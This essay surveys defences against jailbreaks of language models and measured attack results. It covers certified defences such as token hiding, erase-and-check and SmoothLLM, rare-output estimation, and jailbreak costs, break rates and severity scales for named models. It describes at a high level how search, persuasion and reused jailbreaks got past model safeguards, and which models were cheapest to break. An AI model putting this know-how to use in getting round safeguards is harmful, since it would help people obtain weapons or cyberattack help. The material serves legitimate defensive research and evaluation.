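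For text, a program can hide tokens at random instead of adding noise. Take a harmful prompt of $n$ tokens. The program keeps $k$ of them, hides the rest, and asks a filter whether what remains looks harmful. It repeats this for many random choices and blocks the prompt if most of the reduced versions look harmful. An attacker may now replace any $r$ tokens. A reduced version that happens to hide all $r$ of them is the same as before the attack, and so is the filter's verdict on it. At worst, every other verdict flips. If the filter flagged a share $p$ of the reduced versions before the attack, it must still flag at least

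$$p - \left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens, the program keeps 5, and the filter flags 97% of the reduced versions. If the attacker replaces two tokens, 55.3% of the reduced versions contain neither of them. The share flagged can therefore fall by at most 44.7 points, to 52.3%, so the program still blocks the prompt. This holds for all of the billions of ways to replace two tokens. There are only 15,504 ways to choose 5 tokens out of 20, so a computer could check them all and make the certificate exact. For longer prompts, the computer has to estimate $p$ from a sample, and the certificate then holds with a stated confidence.

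With three replaced tokens, the guaranteed share is only 36.9%, so the certificate fails. The developer can cover more replacements by hiding more of the prompt, but to cover 20 in a long prompt, the program would have to keep no more than about 3% of the tokens. A filter can rarely tell what someone is asking from so little text.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, try to reduce this drawback. They hide tokens only in the part of the prompt that an attacker could change and train the model to work out the meaning of damaged text. On Llama-3, the success rate of attacks that use the model's gradients fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter single characters. The 1.2% rate was measured against particular attacks, while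 the certificate covers every attack that changes no more than a limited number of tokens.

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, covers attacks that add text rather than replace it. A program runs a filter on the whole prompt, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each erasure, up to a set maximum. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the maximum is 20 and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the 21 versions is the original request. The attack therefore fails if the filter flags the original, whichever of the $10^{100}$ possible 20-token strings the attacker chose.

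The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 12-token request with 20 added tokens, the program needs 21 checks if the additions must come at the end, 451 if they can form a block anywhere in the prompt, and about 4 billion if they can be scattered. More checks also mean more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000 would block about 2% of harmless prompts after 21 independent checks and 36% after 451. The real figures would be lower, because the versions of a prompt are too similar for the checks to be independent, but the increase is hard to avoid.

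SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate holds only if an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this is rarely true in practice, because the success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It uses a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters have changed. This is more realistic, but it describes known attacks, and an attacker who knows about the defence can look for a prompt that still works after random character changes.

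None of these certificates covers an ordinary paraphrase. A request that has been reworded, put into verse or translated may share hardly any tokens with the original, and many of the most effective jailbreaks are of this type. Each certificate also starts from a particular harmful prompt that the filter already recognises, so an attacker can get around it by starting from one the filter misses. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) seeks guarantees for whole conversations, where the attacker has even more freedom.

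### Estimating what sampling can't reach

A developer might settle for showing that bad behaviour is extremely rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tried to estimate such probabilities without having to observe a failure. They used very small language models, with one, two and four layers. For each of eight simple types of random input, such as strings of English words, they estimated how often the model's most probable next token would be a chosen unlikely token.

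They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how likely each output was, and chose targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could then run the model only 65,536 times. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target.

Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the target, then correct for having looked in unusual places, as Angell and colleagues did with an unsafe copy of a model. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, never needs to find such an input. It records the model's final activations on $n$ random inputs and splits each into two parts, $a$ and $b$. The part $a$ lies along a direction that matters for the target, and $b$ is the rest. The method then combines every $a$ with every $b$ and counts how many of the combinations would produce the target:

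$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ gives the target}\}$$

Splitting each of 65,536 real activations into two parts and recombining the parts in every possible pairing produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations, enough to detect events with a probability of 1 in a billion. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

All three methods beat ordinary sampling, and the two that search for inputs did best. Wu and Hilton are still more interested in methods that don't search, because a search will wrongly give a probability of zero if an adversarial prompt is too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of each code is easy to calculate. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability.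 With a search method, that amounts to adversarial training, but with a method that doesn't search, it might remove failures that no attacker has found yet.

The comparison made all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this adjustment by using a score that can handle estimates of zero. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a chance of 1 in a billion is nine successive chances of 1 in 10. It had less bias than quadratic logit decomposition and scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, as they might in a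 safety audit, quadratic logit decomposition could score better because it tends to overestimate.

Both papers study tiny models and a single output token, but a harmful answer is hundreds of tokens long. Even a perfect estimate would be an average over some distribution of prompts. To show that no bad prompt exists, the estimate would have to be smaller than the probability of the least likely prompt. With $10^{5000}$ equally likely prompts, it would have to be below $10^{-5000}$, and the experiments only tested probabilities down to $10^{-9}$.

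### What a certificate for every prompt would need

A proof that no adversarial prompt remains in a current assistant would have to cover every conversation up to the maximum length, including every document, web page and image the model might receive. It would also have to specify the exact weights and surrounding software, since an update to either could invalidate it.

Nobody can check so many prompts one by one, so the proof would have to handle them in large groups. Formal verification does this for small neural networks. A common technique replaces each number entering the network with a range, then calculates a range for each layer that contains every possible output. These ranges are often far too wide. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the technique may report that $x - x$ lies between −1 and 1, even though it is always 0, because it treats the two $x$'s as unrelated. Over dozens of layers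 these errors build up until the final range allows any output, and the proof fails even if the model is safe. A developer might have to train the model to keep the ranges narrow, which could make it less capable.

Finally, a proof needs an exact definition of bad behaviour, and nobody has one for harm. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model's classification. For example, one could define buggy code as any program that GPT-4 labels as buggy. That definition is precise enough for a proof, but the proof would only show how the judge model would classify the responses. A harmful response that the judge misclassified would count as safe, and the judge is a language model with adversarial inputs of its own.

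Guarantees for every prompt are already possible when the behaviour to be prevented can be defined exactly. An edit that stops a model from ever writing "purple" takes a few lines of code, and a programmer can verify it by reading them. Emde and colleagues can bound the probability of any forbidden response that they can write down, and CaMeL's interpreter can ensure that no email adds a step to an agent's plan. Each guarantee comes from a component simple enough to analyse completely, so nobody has to understand what the language model has learned.

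## How hard is it to break the newest models?

Nobody can yet prove that a general assistant has no adversarial prompts, but testers can measure how much work it takes to find one. In 2026, several groups measured this in dollars, hours of expert time, or successes per attempt. Testers broke some models within minutes, while other models withstood every attack in a large test.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

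*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what it costs to attack four leading models. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them into more than 100 million different attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They ran all 1,500 against the models through the companies' own interfaces, so the tests included each company's filters as well as its model.

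The harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each attack first had to work on at least half of a small sample of requests on a subject. Attacks that passed were tested on a larger sample and then on a full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set for at least one subject.

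| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that breaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks alone costs $24. Its cost estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as market prices. An expert didn't need to search much, since 77% of their attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks. None of the attacks worked on two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

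The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. Under the rule given earlier for clean test records, if 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreaks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 100 million possible attacks would include about 300,000 universal jailbreaks against Fable 5.

The scoring also made it harder for an attack to count as universal. When people checked a sample of responses, they found that the automatic judges had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. If the judges missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal.

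A more important limitation is that Timm and colleagues excluded every attack that learns from the target's responses, because such attacks cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." That is fair for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, since competitors already use defences that stop the same attacks. But the test couldn't reveal a technological limit for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because it left out the attacks most likely to expose one.

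### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute lets its experts adapt their attacks and measures how long they take to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. For biological misuse, the time needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the two times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

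The improvement was uneven. Davies, who works at the institute, said that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. Davies attributed this difference to companies concentrating on a few kinds of misuse. A model can therefore look very robust in its developer's report and still produce toxic text after a few minutes of effort.

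GPT-5.6 allows a direct comparison between fixed attacks and experts who adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the model's safeguards the company's most robust yet. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent that cites the system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the model seemed to lose none of its skill. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks it received before releasing the model.

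A week after the system card came out, none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's last-minute fixes may have helped, but they targeted the specific attacks the institute had reported. More likely, the results differed because experts who could study the model's responses found weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks missed.

Some widely used models are far easier to break. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It refused every harmful request they made directly, but under three kinds of attack it complied with 98% to 100% of requests in every subject they tested. The attacks took a person about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest reused, without changes, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model.

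The model's test error on direct requests was zero, but its worst-case error was close to 1. Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

### Breaks per attempt

In Hazard Hunt, a public contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, participants attacked 24 models without knowing which was which. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

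Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests to test new releases. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates for biological weapons were higher for all three, at 6.2%, 3.3% and 2.9% respectively. These rates aren't comparable with the Hazard Hunt rates, which depend on what the participants chose to try.

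The tracker also shows a total of 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The total isn't labeled with a contest and covers 26 models, while Hazard Hunt had 24, so it shouldn't be read as Hazard Hunt's result. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, so the average break rate combines a minority who succeeded, some of them many times, with a majority who never did.

In an earlier contest, from March to April 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4%. The small difference between 3.4% and 2.8% is a poor measure of progress, because the tasks and models changed and the attackers had more than a year to improve. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, helped to analyse another Gray Swan contest, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models working as agents.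 They broke every model at least once.

### How much of the improvement comes from training?

Most of these measurements cover a whole product, so a low break rate may reflect a well-trained model, a good filter, or both. Rankings that include open-weight models can mislead by comparing products that may have filters with models that have none. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which scores models on how well they refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. One of its five tests checks whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces but runs open-weight models locally without safety filters.

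This realistically reflects what a determined attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave out the filters. But a closed model's higher score doesn't show that it has better safety training than an open one. The same applies to Davies's estimate that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* makes the best attempt to separate harmful answers from missing replies. It tested attacks on three Claude models and recorded how often they got no reply, as well as how often they succeeded. An attack succeeded only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the response was harmful. The table compares an attack that searches for better prompts by learning from the model's responses with one that rewrites the request persuasively and tries it only once.

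| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search: success, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Search: success, attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: success, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion: success, attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Search: success on cybersecurity requests, all attempts | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
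| Search: success on information and politics, all attempts | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are almost equally robust to search when attempts without a reply are left out. When those attempts are included, Fable 5 looks considerably more robust. The study treats the missing replies as the model declining to engage, but it doesn't establish whether the model or one of Anthropic's filters was responsible. The results by subject suggest it was the filters. Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on information and politics but far better on cybersecurity, where Anthropic had set its filters more strictly than for earlier models.

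This experiment can't establish how much of Fable 5's resistance to persuasion comes from training. Its advantage remains among the attempts that got a reply, which suggests that training helped, but an output filter would remove exactly the harmful responses that should count against the model. The published rates imply that about 39% of persuasion attempts against Fable 5 got no reply. The model's own failure rate would be 0.4% if a filter had stopped no harmful answers in those cases, and nearly 40% if it had stopped one in every case. The true rate is probably much closer to the lower figure.

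Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 under both attacks, although a newer model generated the attacks against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. On child safety requests, however, the search attack's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. FAR.AI also found mixed results when it compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in every other subject the number against Grok 4.5 was comparable or larger.

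The evidence so far suggests that filters work better than safety training against jailbreaks about weapons. Filters were far more effective in Anthropic's 2025 tests. Timm and colleagues also attribute the strongest results in their test to more than a year of work on layered defences.

Training has worked better against prompt injection, as the results for GPT-5.6 and the retrained GPT-5 Mini showed. This may be because a program can check exactly whether an injection worked.

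### Do size and thinking time help?

Size alone hasn't made models reliably robust, although more capable models might be expected to recognise more attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe and colleagues attacked models of many sizes on classification tasks, which have clear right answers. Without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power for the same gain.

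Capability and resistance to jailbreaks are also only weakly related in commercial models. Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (a correlation of about 0.3). F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) reports that open models are catching up with closed ones in capability, while the differences in security stay about the same. F5 sells security products, but FAR.AI's results on Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also show that a developer can build a very capable model without making it hard to break.

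Giving a model more time to reason has shown more promise. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer without training them on the attacks. In many tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation. There were important exceptions, especially harmful requests where the rules were ambiguous and a model may still decide, after thinking longer, that they allow the answer.

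Longer reasoning also gives attackers something new to target. Zaremba and colleagues explored attacks that try to make a model reason less or waste its reasoning. The theorem in *RAPO* suggests that attackers can also increase the amount of reasoning a model needs before it can refuse by adding harmless ideas to a prompt. Timm and colleagues ran the most vulnerable models at their highest reasoning settings because they expected this to make the models harder to break, but they didn't measure the effect. Even at those settings, Grok 4.5 had hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

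Howe and colleagues also found that attackers gained more from additional computing power than defenders did, for every model they studied. Attacks became steadily more successful as the researchers used more computing power on them, whether or not the target had gone through adversarial training. The researchers thought that larger adversarially trained models might eventually give defenders the advantage, but they were extrapolating from models far smaller than today's leading ones.

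In some settings, attackers get diminishing returns from searching longer. In the tests on Claude models, about half of the successful searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 needed only the first of at most three rounds of refinement. But three rounds is a short search, and the attacking models were fairly small. When Nasr and colleagues gave adaptive attacks plenty of computation, the attacks broke defences that had looked almost perfect.

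A developer who makes a model reason longer pays for the extra computation on every request, including harmless ones, while attackers pay only for their own attempts. But a large company can spend far more than nearly any attacker, and one round of training protects all its users. The evidence still suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides spend the same amount. No published experiment has tested whether this holds for the largest models, or whether a developer's bigger budget can make up for it.

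### What a break rate of 0.3% allows

GPT-6.1 Terra's rate of 0.3% was the lowest in Hazard Hunt. Suppose that every attempt against it had that chance of success, independently of the others. The number of attempts $N$ that gives an attacker a 95% chance of at least one break is then

$$(1-0.003)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx 1{,}000$$

At Nemotron's rate of 11.4%, the attacker would need only 25 attempts. Raising that number to 1,000 is a large improvement, but an automated attacker can easily make 1,000 attempts. Cutting the rate by another factor of ten would raise the number to about 10,000. Unless the rate reached exactly zero, some finite number of attempts would be enough.

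Real attempts aren't equally likely to succeed. A beginner might never break the model, while a skilled attacker might need far fewer than 1,000 tries. A single prompt can also work reliably even when the overall break rate is low.

The difference between 25 and 1,000 attempts matters for the budget sense of elimination, because an attacker who needs more attempts gives the company more chances to notice and block the account. A higher cost also discourages less determined attackers. But that cost applies only to finding a jailbreak the first time, not to reusing it. An attacker can also switch to a model that is cheaper to break, so a cost of over $14,000 for Fable 5 does little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58.

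### Grading the jailbreaks that remain

As long as some jailbreaks remain, developers and governments need a way to tell the serious ones from the trivial ones. After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published an early draft of a cybersecurity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Its levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

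The level depends on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A high score requires output that would help an expert, and output full of errors scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to sort through it. Breadth is how many targets and tasks the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

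Adding the four scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy to use it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing.

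Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it means that the same jailbreak counts as less severe once other companies release stronger models, even if the harm it could help someone do hasn't changed. Moonshot's standard for releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same weakness. A jailbreak's score can also rise overnight when somebody posts it online, because discoverability affects the score.

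In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The ratings take into account capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's criteria.

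With a shared scale, US officials could have asked Anthropic in June to fix any jailbreak above a certain level, instead of demanding, as WIRED reported, a model that nobody could jailbreak. But the scale alone wouldn't have ended the argument. Anthropic said less capable models could do everything that Amazon's technique had got Fable 5 to do, which would have made the technique's capability gain zero and its level 0. To settle the argument, Sacks would have had to accept that score, although he considered the bypass serious almost by definition.
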